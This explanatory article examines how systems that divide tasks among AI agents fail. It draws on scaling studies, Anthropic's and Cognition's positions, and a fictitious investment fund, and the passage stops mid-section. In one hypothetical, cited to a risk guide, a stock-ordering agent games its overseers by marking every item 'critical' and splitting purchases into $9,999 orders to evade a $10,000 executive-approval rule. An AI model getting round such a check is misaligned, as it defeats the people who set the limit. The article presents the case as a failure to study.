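# How systems that divide a task among specialised AI agents fail

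## Systems that divide a task among agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work together on a task. In one common design, the system divides the task into parts, gives each part to a specialised program, runs the programs at the same time and combines their results. An investment firm could use such a system to study a company before buying its shares, with one program reading the company's accounts while others review the news, the share price and the state of the economy. The appeal is speed and breadth. But mistakes in dividing the task, giving each program the background it needs or combining the results can make the final result wrong, even when each program does its own part competently.

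### Agents, orchestrators and workers

An *agent* is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works towards a goal in a loop. It reads its situation, uses a tool such as a web search or a database, reads the result and repeats. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the AI company Anthropic defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

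Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define the loop more exactly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which holds its instructions and everything it has done and seen. The model uses that history to choose an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment returns an observation, *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ), and the pair (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) joins the history for the next step. If the history outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), the software shortens it. So an agent works from its instructions, its own findings and whatever its model learned in training. It learns what another agent is doing only if a message or a tool adds that information to its history.

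*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes agents from workflows, which also use language models but follow a sequence of steps that a programmer has fixed in advance. Some of the same failures occur in workflows, including errors that carry over from one step to the next.

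The *orchestrator* is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and usually combines the results. A *worker* is a specialised agent that carries out one subtask, and its *brief* is the instructions and background it receives with that subtask. Developers also call the orchestrator a "lead agent" and a worker a "subagent".

In the research feature that Anthropic described in 2025, a lead agent divides a search among worker agents. A user might ask, for example, for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the context window beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan might otherwise be lost. It then creates the workers and gives each a piece of the search. The workers search the web in parallel,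 evaluate the results, refine their queries and send back condensed findings. The lead agent waits for all the workers to finish and cannot steer them in the meantime, and the workers cannot coordinate with one another. It then merges the findings and decides whether to run another round of searches. When it has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find the passages that support the claims.

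That last step is a fairly narrow check, because a passage that supports a claim can be mistaken, and looking for supporting passages will not reveal a company that every worker left out.

### Origins and present use

The design is much older than language models. Randall Davis and Reid Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, split the work into four activities that still apply: decomposing the problem, distributing the parts, solving them and synthesising an answer. Processors were becoming cheap, and they thought it might be easier to coordinate twenty medium-sized machines than to build one machine twenty times as large. Their method was the contract net, which Smith had presented in *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* in 1979. A machine with a task announces it, machines with spare capacity bid, and the first machine awards the job. They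 demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped traffic across a large area. McArthur and colleagues, in a 1982 paper also titled *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving*, treated each aircraft in air-traffic control as an agent, and observed that interacting agents face coordination problems that a single agent does not. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, see today's coordination failures as a continuation of these old problems. They consider the way the problems arise to be new, because developers now assign roles in ordinary language, and the agents' rules for communicating are mostly implicit and not formally verified.

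Parallel agents are in everyday use in programming in 2026. *Run agents in parallel*, from Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, describes several arrangements. Subagents do a side task in their own context and return a summary to the conversation that started them. In an agent team, which is still experimental and off by default, the members claim work from a shared task list and communicate directly. In a dynamic workflow, a script contains the plan, runs many subagents and checks their results against one another. Suggested uses include auditing a whole codebase and migrating 500 files. Another command splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each with its own copy of the files. The workers in all these arrangements are sessions of Claude, so the specialists have much in common. The documentation is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no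 figures for how many customers use each arrangement.

### An invented fund

The following investment fund is fictitious, and so are all its numbers. It manages $100 million and runs nine agents.

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides each request, writes the briefs, combines the findings |
| Filings agent | Reads company accounts and regulatory filings |
| News agent | Reads news about the companies |
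| Prices agent | Analyses share prices and trading volumes |
| Economy agent | Follows interest rates, inflation and growth |
| Two portfolio agents | Turn research into proposed trades, each for its own part of the portfolio, out of shared cash |
| Risk agent | Checks proposed trades against the fund's limits |
| Execution agent | Places the approved orders in the market |

Only some of this work can be done in parallel. The four research agents can all start at the same time because none needs another's findings to begin. Kim and colleagues recorded a similar split on a test of financial analysis. One agent covered regulation and news, another covered company filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their results.

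The steps from research to a trade have to happen in order. A portfolio agent needs the research, the risk agent needs a proposed trade, and the execution agent needs approval. Starting the risk agent early gains nothing, because it has no trade to check. Giving each step to a different agent can merely look like a division of labour. Kim and colleagues give an example from a planning test in the game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. The multi-agent system gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and all the agents could already see the inventory.

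Several agents can also answer the *same* question. If the orchestrator asked three agents whether a company's shares were too expensive and took the majority view, that would be repetition. Reid and colleagues point out that voting or averaging can correct individual mistakes. This works only if the agents do not all make the same mistake. A divided task lacks this protection. If the filings agent overlooks a footnote about a lawsuit, no other agent has the job of reading it.

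### Who can see what

The pattern of which agents can send messages to which others is the system's *topology*. Kim and colleagues compare four.

In an **independent** system, the workers never communicate with one another. Each sends its output to an aggregator, a final step that combines the outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joined the texts end to end without comparing them. If the fund's four research agents worked this way, the filings agent could report falling sales while the news agent reported record demand. Both statements would appear in the final document, and nothing in the system would detect the conflict.

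In a **centralised** system, an orchestrator coordinates the workers. It can run several rounds, so it can notice the conflict over sales and send a worker back to look again. The workers still see only their briefs and their own tool results, and Reid and colleagues note that they generally have no view of the full task. The orchestrator has the widest view, but it sees only summaries of the workers' findings. If a worker reads 300 pages and returns one, the orchestrator doesn't see what the worker left out. Davis and Smith argued against putting one machine in charge because requests for decisions would pile up there and its failure would bring down everything else. Many of today's systems are built this way despite that weakness, so that the findings can be combined in one place.

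In a **decentralised** system, every agent can message every other and none is in charge. Four research agents form six pairs, and all nine of the fund's agents would form 36. The agents exchange views in rounds until they reach a consensus, and each keeps its own record of the debate. All of them can hear about the conflict over sales, but no agent is responsible for settling it.

The **hybrid** topology keeps the orchestrator and adds a limited number of direct links between workers. The filings agent could ask the news agent about the sales figure without going through the orchestrator. Unless the design copies such messages to the orchestrator, it receives only the outcome when two workers settle a point between themselves.

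These patterns describe communication, meaning which agents send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from coordination, which means splitting the task, tracking its progress and deciding when to stop. An orchestrator can receive every message and still coordinate the work badly. No single topology works best on every kind of task.

### Failure modes and risks

A *failure mode* is a specific way a system can fail. A *risk*, as Reid and colleagues use the word, also includes how likely the failure is and how bad its consequences would be. One failure mode is that the fund's two portfolio agents might both spend the same cash. To illustrate the risk, suppose this happened on one trading day in 200 and cost $40,000 each time. The expected loss would be $40,000 ÷ 200, or $200 a day. The same failure might cost almost nothing in a fund with a large cash reserve.

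Three failure modes come up again and again, and Reid and colleagues illustrate each with a hypothetical company. (A finer classification, known as MAST, distinguishes 14 failure modes; Kim and colleagues sort the errors they observed into its three broad groups, which are faulty specification, misalignment between agents and failed verification.)

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but take incompatible actions. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent reads the same forecast and raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. The inventory and pricing agents were both trying to profit from the surge, and either response might have been sensible without the other.

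With *conflicting objectives*, an agent improves its own measure but makes the overall result worse. The retailer judges one agent by whether products are in stock and another by how little money is tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything "critical". The cash agent responds by requiring a senior executive's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of stock at unpredictable times.

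A *cascade* is the spread of one agent's error to others that rely on its output. For example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then buys materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. These three agents respond reasonably to the forecast they receive, but it is ten times too high.

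Distinguishing the three failures is useful because they need different fixes. Better chart reading would have prevented the cascade, but it would not have helped with the consoles, where the problem was that nobody had compared the two plans. A more capable stock agent might well have found cleverer ways around the spending limit.

### Correct parts, wrong whole

Reid and colleagues point out that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. Similarly, a group can produce a wrong result even if each agent does its own job correctly. Suppose the fund may hold no more than 10% of its money, $10 million, in any one company. Each portfolio agent sees only its own part of the portfolio, and two of them each decide to buy $7 million of the same company's shares. The risk agent checks the two proposals separately, comparing each with the fund's holdings at the start of the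 day, which include none of these shares. It finds that each purchase would put 7% of the fund's money in the company, so it approves both. The fund ends the day with 14% of its money, $14 million, in one company. Every agent followed its instructions, but none was assigned to add up the purchases.

The system can misjudge evidence in the same way. Suppose the filings agent reports that a company has won a large contract, and the news agent reports it too, from an article based on the filing. Both reports are accurate, but the orchestrator counts them as two independent sources when both come from the filing.

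Davis and Smith traced this kind of trouble to dividing the task. Agents could avoid redundant and conflicting work if each knew everything the others were doing. But supplying all that information is impractical, and it partly defeats the purpose of letting each agent attend to one part of the problem and ignore the rest. So each agent has only a partial view. Agents also lack knowledge of who needs to know what, and this seems to be the harder problem. Telling the risk agent to add up the day's purchases is easy once somebody has realised that the total matters.

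They did not conclude that dividing a task is hopeless, because in the problems they had in mind, what happens in one part usually affects only a few others, so each agent needs to deal with only a few other agents. The extent of this varies even within the fund. The economy agent can work all morning without hearing from the filings agent, but the two portfolio agents share cash and limits, so a purchase by either can change what the other may do.

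## Deciding whether to divide the task

A developer must decide case by case whether to divide a task. Opinions differ on how often division helps, and Anthropic and Cognition, which both sell programming agents, publicly took opposing positions in 2025. A sensible order is to measure how well one agent does the whole task, map which parts depend on which, estimate how much overhead coordination will add, and then compare the divided system with the single agent at the same budget. A developer can sometimes decide after any of the first three steps, without building the divided system.

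### The single-agent baseline

The single-agent baseline is how well one agent does the whole task with the same tools as the team and a comparable budget. Suppose a fund collects 100 past research questions with known answers, and one agent answers 70 correctly. That score limits how much dividing the task can help, since even a flawless team would answer only 30 more correctly.

The score also has a margin of error. With 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, and with 20 questions, anywhere from 50% to 90%. In either case, a three-point lead over the single agent would be very weak evidence that the team is better.

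The 30 wrong answers are worth reading before anyone adds agents. If the agent went wrong because three long filings overflowed its context window, giving each filing to a separate worker might help. If it misunderstood an accounting rule, a worker running on the same model will probably misunderstand it too.

### Dependencies between the parts

To map the dependencies, the developer lists the subtasks and draws an arrow from one to another wherever the second needs the first one's result. Subtasks with no path of arrows between them can run at the same time. The map should also show shared resources, such as the cash that the fund's two portfolio agents both spend.

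The map gives an upper limit on the time that division can save. Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to study a company. It spends 80 minutes on research that can be divided evenly among agents, and 20 on planning and combining, which can't be divided. Eight agents need 20 + 80 ÷ 8 = 30 minutes, which is 3.3 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* agents, the speed-up is at most 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*). This is Amdahl's law. If 80% of the work can run in parallel, the speed-up can't exceed five times, however many agents are added, because the 20 minutes of planning and combining remain.

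Real tasks rarely divide into equal subtasks. If reading the filings takes 50 of the 80 minutes and one agent has to do all of it, the study takes at least 70 minutes however many other agents work on it, which is only a 1.4-fold speed-up.

If a study has eight parts that must all be right, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the whole study is right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). For the whole study to be right 95% of the time, each part would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

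A single agent that does all eight parts faces the same multiplication, so this calculation is not in itself an argument against multi-agent systems. Dividing the task lowers the overall success rate only if it lowers the 95% for each part, for example because a worker lacks background that the single agent would have had, and raises it if a worker with one narrow job gets that job right more often. The calculation also assumes that the parts fail independently. The whole could be right up to 95% of the time if all eight parts tend to fail on the same occasions, perhaps because they use the same faulty data, but only 60% of the time if no two parts ever fail together.

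### The cost of coordination

The 3.3-fold speed-up leaves out the time the orchestrator spends writing briefs and merging results. If that takes two minutes per agent, eight agents need 46 minutes, a 2.2-fold speed-up. Six agents would need about 45 minutes and twenty would need 64, so beyond about six, each extra agent makes the study slower.

Kim and colleagues counted the turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that each design took. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns. Three independent agents averaged 11.4 in total, decentralised systems 26.1, centralised systems 27.7 and hybrid systems 44.3. The hybrid systems also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised systems. The researchers fitted a curve to the average turn counts, in which turns grow faster than the number of agents, reaching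 about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. The curve is based on a handful of designs, so the figure for ten agents is mostly extrapolation. They also tested teams of up to nine agents directly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from centralised teams of more than five.

How fast the overhead grows depends on the design. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), performance kept improving up to 128 agents, all running on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The agents in that system, ScaleMAS, publish their findings to a shared datastore, without being assigned jobs or waiting for one another. The paper also includes conventional designs whose returns shrank or turned negative as they grew, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, and attributes this to the lack of any limit on how much agents read of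 what the others write. Because ScaleMAS has no division of labour, its results are better evidence about communication overhead than about whether to split a task into assigned parts.

### What the scaling study found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is the largest comparison of the alternatives. Kim and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in each of the four topologies. They ran nine models on four tests and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. All the designs had the same tools and prompts, and the researchers describe the computing budgets as matched.

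The table gives the average share of tasks that the systems completed correctly. The scores with two decimals are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Test | One agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 0.349 | 0.631, centralised | 0.55, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 0.318 | 0.347, decentralised | 0.21, independent |
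| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | 0.664, decentralised | 0.56, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.522 | 0.511, hybrid | 0.444, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350, independent | 0.278, centralised |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | 0.346, hybrid | 0.170, independent |

Using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the tests and designs. That average is almost meaningless because it combines an 81% improvement on Finance-Agent with a 70% decline on PlanCraft.

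The traces, which are the full records of the runs, suggest why the two tests differ so much. On a Finance-Agent question about a merger, the single agent searched the news and got superficial results. It then searched company filings in little depth and spent turns three to seven following one lead after another, and its research ended up too narrow. The centralised system's three specialists worked at the same time, and each returned something the orchestrator could use.

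In PlanCraft, each move changes which moves are possible next. When three agents divided the work of making a stone wall, two had nothing useful to do but still spent tokens on messages, which left less of the budget for working out the moves. Letting the agents communicate helped, since the hybrid systems scored twice as high as the independent ones, but they still did much worse than a single agent.

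Difficulty alone does not explain the difference. Kim and colleagues gave every test a complexity score from 0 to 1, and Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same. The score partly reflects how badly multi-agent systems did on each test, so it is not an independent predictor of their performance. The fund's research resembles Finance-Agent, while its steps from proposed trade to execution are closer to PlanCraft.

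The independent design joined the agents' texts without a vote, which is a poor way to produce a single correct sequence of moves. Its score of 0.170 on PlanCraft is therefore evidence against careless merging, but it is little evidence about asking three agents the same question and taking the majority answer.

It is also unclear whether the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues state that every system used the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average, but also that the multi-agent systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Both statements can't be true of the same quantity. Their settings allowed the single agent at most 10 iterations, while a centralised system's three workers could each run up to three iterations in each of up to five rounds, or 45 in all. If the teams did more work, that may explain part of their gain on Finance-Agent. Their loss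 on PlanCraft would then be more convincing, because they did worse despite having a larger budget.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised systems 4.4-fold. In a January 2026 post on Google Research's website, they explained error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Many readers would misread the 17.2 figure as meaning that a team of independent agents gets the answer wrong 17 times as often as a single agent.

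That is arithmetically impossible. In the paper's summary of results, the single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, so they failed 53.4% of the time. A system that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The paper defines two measures. The *trace-level* figures, 17.2 and 4.4, use the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. The *task-level* figure is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in their summary give 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for centralised systems. The ratio varies widely around these averages. On Finance-Agent, central coordination cut the failure rate from 65% to 37%, a ratio of 0.57, while on PlanCraft, independent agents raised it from 43% to 83%, a ratio of 1.9.

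The trace-level figures also give only one number for each topology across all six tests, so they cannot show whether errors spread more easily in financial research than in programming. Error amplification had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for their other measures (*p* = 0.66).

The misreading already appears in later work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how much dividing a task can multiply failures. If an undetected error in any part makes the whole fail, *n* agents fail at most *n* times as often as one agent that is as reliable as a single part. With eight parts that are each 95% reliable, the whole fails 34% of the time, which is 6.7 times the 5% failure rate of one part and within the limit of 8. The paper then cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with its theory. But the independent systems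 had three agents, so their limit is 3, and 17.2 must measure something else.

### How far the predictions reach

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given system will do from inputs such as the strength of the language model, the number of tools and the single-agent score. Its R² (the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for) was 0.513 in their January post, which covered 180 configurations on four tests. It dropped to 0.373 when they added two more tests. A version with only three simple inputs, the strength of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together add 0.013.

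Predicting which design will perform best is easier than predicting its score, and the statistical model did better at it. It identified the best design for 87% of the configurations held back from the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. However, those configurations came from the same six tests as those used to fit it. When the researchers tried three newer AI models on BrowseComp-Plus, the statistical model predicted that the hybrid design would be best for each, and it was wrong all three times.

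The study is also the source of a popular rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of the tasks right. The rule fits the detailed results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench well. Wherever a single agent scored below 45%, at least one of the four multi-agent designs beat it. At 45% or above, a multi-agent design did better only once, raising GPT-5's score on SWE-bench from 65% to 70%. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. The best of four noisy scores will often beat a single noisy score, especially one that was low partly by bad luck.

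The statistical evidence for the 45% rule is weaker than its popularity suggests. The researchers call the declining benefit of coordination their most robust finding, citing a result that survives their strictest checks (*p* = 0.004). But that result links the single-agent score to performance in general, which mostly reflects the fact that easy tasks are easy for every system. The term for the declining benefit of extra agents does not survive the same check (*p* = 0.105). Developers can still use the rule to judge when to be suspicious of adding agents. A fund whose single agent scores 70% should want good evidence before it pays for a team, but a score of 44% is not a reason to build one.

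### One agent against several at the same budget

Comparing a team of agents with a single agent on the same budget shows how much of the team's gain comes from dividing the work rather than from spending more. Suppose the fund's single agent gets 70 questions right at $2 a question, and its team gets 76 right at $6 a question. The fund could also spend $6 a question on the single agent, by letting it work longer or by running it three times and choosing among the answers. If the single agent then got 75 right, dividing the work would account for only one of the team's six extra right answers.

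*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five multi-agent designs on the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Each multi-agent design had to split that budget among its agents. The questions were multi-hop, meaning that answering them requires a chain of facts, as in finding the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain car.

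At 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 0.418 across four models and two sets of questions, while the five multi-agent designs ranged from 0.333 to 0.388. At 10,000 tokens, three of the five scored 0.420 to 0.423, almost matching the single agent's 0.426. The design that split each question into parallel subtasks, the one most like the fund's research team, scored only 0.399. The multi-agent designs were clearly better only at 100 tokens, too few for either approach to reason properly.

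Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see and *M* the messages the agents pass on. The messages are made from *C*, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does. This is the data processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). The messages may contain less information, for example if an agent's summary of a filing leaves out a crucial footnote.

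The argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of all the text it is given, which real models don't do. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text. When they replaced 70% of it with random words or blanks, a team of agents working in sequence beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. Dividing the work might therefore make sense when one agent can't pick out the relevant parts of a document, but not merely because the document is long or cluttered.

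The single agent and the sequential team also made different errors. Tran and Kiela compared them on 1,175 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The team mentioned about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had never considered. More often, the team drifted from the question, or found the right answer and then lost it before the end.

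Multi-hop questions are poorly suited to a team because each step depends on the one before. The agents also had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several agents search different sources at once. It also measured tokens but not time, and a fund that needs an answer before the market opens might pay three times as much to have it in half an hour.

A single agent can also play every role in turn, within one conversation. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a single agent working this way matched or slightly outperformed the original multi-agent system at much lower cost, largely because it could reuse the computation it had already done on the earlier text. This finding applies to systems in which every agent runs on the same model. The approach saves money but not time, since the roles follow one another. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) also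 conclude from earlier literature that simpler systems generally perform better when cost and computation are equal. Their examples of simpler systems include sampling several answers from one model and keeping the best.

A team may still be the better choice on a fixed budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, derives conditions under which extra agents improve the result and others under which they ruin it. Adding more of the same agents does not fix two of the obstacles it discusses, which are agents that fail in the same way and messages that fill up the context window.

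### Whether stronger models make division less useful

A team probably adds less when the model is stronger, because a stronger model gets more right by itself and can keep more of the task in view. On SWE-bench Verified, where most of the models already did well alone, all four multi-agent designs scored lower on average than one agent. Tran and Kiela ran their hardest questions on a series of Gemini models with no limit on thinking. The single agent and the sequential team both improved with stronger models, but the team never gained a consistent advantage.

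Stronger models may not be better at correcting one another, either. According to *Position* (2026), large models in groups reach near-total agreement and correct almost no errors, while small models stay more independent. The paper attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive justifications, so that others defer to them even when they are wrong. This matters most when agents debate, and much less when they never see one another's output.

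By contrast, Kim and colleagues argue in their January post that smarter models increase the need for multi-agent systems, provided the design suits the task. Their best evidence is their test of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. With the best multi-agent design, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.45 to 0.48, Gemini 3 Pro from 0.36 to 0.50 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.34 to 0.48. The two Gemini gains, of around 40%, are far larger than the 9% that the best design achieved on the same test with the older models. But they come from one test, with the best of four designs chosen after the fact, and the doubts about the matched budgets apply here too.

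The two positions can be reconciled. Stronger models reduce the benefit of dividing tasks that one agent can already do, but people then tend to give those models harder tasks, on which a single agent again falls short and a team may help. The evidence doesn't establish how often this will happen, and none of these experiments used the strongest models of autumn 2026.

A model's general capability score is not much help in deciding whether to divide a task. The three newer models had identical scores on Kim and colleagues' capability index, yet their single-agent results ranged from 0.34 to 0.45, and the benefit of using a team ranged from 7% to 41%. A fund choosing between one agent and nine would have learned more from tests on its own 100 questions.

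## Dividing the task and instructing the agents

To divide a task, somebody has to choose where one worker's job ends and the next one's begins, and write briefs that the workers can follow without having seen the discussion behind them. In some systems a programmer does both in advance. In others the orchestrator does both for every request, and the developer can influence the division only through the orchestrator's instructions or training.

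### Drawing the boundaries

A task is easier to divide by starting from outputs than from roles. The name "filings agent" doesn't make clear which agent should report a lawsuit that appears in both the accounts and the newspapers. A list of each output, what it depends on and the one agent responsible for it settles such questions before work begins. For a study of the fictitious toolmaker Arden Tools, the invented fund's list might start like this.

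| Output | Depends on | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Debts and when they fall due | Accounts | Filings agent |
| Lawsuits and the sums at stake | Accounts, news reports | Filings agent |
| Changes of management | News reports | News agent |
| Share-price reaction to the latest results | Price data, the time the results came out | Prices agent |
| Expected inflation | Economic data | Economy agent |
| Value of one share | All of the above | A portfolio agent |

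The agent that owns an output is responsible for it even if other agents contribute. For example, the news agent can send the filings agent an article about a lawsuit, but the filings agent decides what goes on the list.

Decisions that must agree should stay with one agent. Suppose Arden will pay its shareholders $5 a share next year and the payment will grow at a steady rate *g*. If investors require a yearly return of *r*, a share is worth 5 ÷ (*r* − *g*). Both rates depend on expected inflation. With inflation at 2%, the fund might use 8% for *r* and 3% for *g*, which makes a share worth $100. With inflation at 4%, both rates rise by two points and the share is still worth $100. But if one agent chooses *r* assuming 2% inflation and another chooses *g* assuming 4%, the answer is 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or $167. Each rate is defensible by itself, so checking each agent's work separately would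 not reveal the problem. One agent should choose both rates, or the orchestrator should fix the inflation figure before anyone starts.

Linked decisions can conflict even when they are kept together. Albayaydh and colleagues cite TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent plans a multi-day trip under many constraints. GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in only 0.6% of its plans, though it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of such models with formal checking programs reached about 65%. These models are old, but the results are a reason to have a program check any constraint that a developer can write as a formula, whichever agent makes the decision.

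A badly drawn boundary tends to produce one of four faults. One is a *gap*, where no agent covers something necessary for the result. If the filings agent reads Arden's accounts and the news agent reads the newspapers, neither may read the transcript of the call in which Arden's managers answered analysts' questions. Gaps are hard to notice afterwards because everything in the final report may be true. It is best to look for them before the work starts, by comparing the list of outputs with the original question.

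*Duplicated work* often occurs alongside a gap in what the agents cover. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Duplication wastes money and can make one piece of evidence look like two.

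A *hidden dependency* is a need for another agent's result that nobody listed. For example, the prices agent needs the date and time at which Arden published its results. If Arden published them on Tuesday after the market closed, the reaction is in Wednesday's prices, and an agent given only the date may measure Tuesday's and report that investors didn't react. A typical sign of this fault is a value in a worker's output that came from neither its brief nor its sources.

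In *false parallelism*, the developer runs two steps at once to save time, despite knowing that one needs the other's result. A portfolio agent might start valuing Arden while the filings agent is still reading, and use last year's debt as a stand-in. Someone then has to redo the valuation when the new figure arrives, or the fund will trade on the old one. The software that starts the agents can prevent this by waiting for the debt table before it starts the valuation.

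### The dispute between Anthropic and Cognition

Problems like the two inflation assumptions led Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, to argue against dividing tasks among parallel agents at all. He wrote the essay for Cognition, the company he co-founded, which sells the programming agent Devin. The essay appeared on 12 June 2025, the day before Anthropic's account of its research system, but Yan later called the timing a coincidence.

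Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One worker misunderstands its job and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Yan doubts that sending both workers the user's request would be enough to fix this, because the orchestrator has usually exchanged several messages with the user and consulted some tools before it divides the work, and any detail from those steps could change what a subtask means. He therefore recommends sharing full traces.

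Even then, two workers running at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may come back in clashing visual styles. Yan argues that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. By default, he would use a single agent that takes the steps in order. If its history outgrows the context window, another model can condense it to the important events and decisions, although he warns that this is hard to get right.

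His essay contains no measurements, and the game is a thought experiment, but the essay does draw on some practical experience. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe a change and a small model carry it out, and the small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, developers more often had one model decide on the change and make it in a single action.

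Anthropic reported that on its internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, so if the single agent had answered 40 out of 100 questions correctly, the team would have answered about 76. Its post doesn't give the scores or the number of questions.

In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain is therefore good evidence that a team can find more than a single agent that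 stops earlier, but it does little to show that dividing the work is better than letting one agent use the same number of tokens.

The two companies agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic's system suits questions with many separate things to look up, such as the board members of every technology company in an index. A mistake about one company's board doesn't affect the others, and the lead agent only has to combine the lists. Anthropic considers the system a poor fit for tasks that have many dependencies or require all the agents to have the same background, including most programming. Yan's argument applies to those tasks, in which the parts have to work together as one product. The fund can therefore have separate agents look up Arden's debts and its changes of management, but it should be wary of having separate agents choose the rates in one valuation.

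Both companies later moved towards more division. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now runs multi-agent systems that work in practice, mostly with several agents contributing ideas or information and only one writing the code. He says that swarms of agents writing in parallel still see little real use. Such swarms have built a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) in demonstrations, but he notes that those projects have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Yet Cognition's Devin now also has a manager agent that splits a large task among child agents, which is close to what he advised against in 2025. He gives no success rate for it. Yan wrote in June 2025 that the subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code mostly just answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. By 2026 they could also work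 in parallel on one large change. Each has its own copy of the files, which keeps them from overwriting one another's work but not from making incompatible choices.

Yan notes that both companies had found that the first practical use was agents that only read, such as web searchers. This is a useful rule, but agents that only read can still give conflicting answers. The two agents that chose rates for Arden's valuation did so, although they only read documents and returned numbers.

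### Writing the brief

Boundaries help only if the workers know about them. Anthropic's early agents gave vague instructions, created 50 workers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. For a fund, the brief should also state units and dates, the decisions that others have already taken, and when to stop.

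Suppose the orchestrator tells the filings agent, "Research Arden Tools' debt." The table shows an improved brief, piece by piece.

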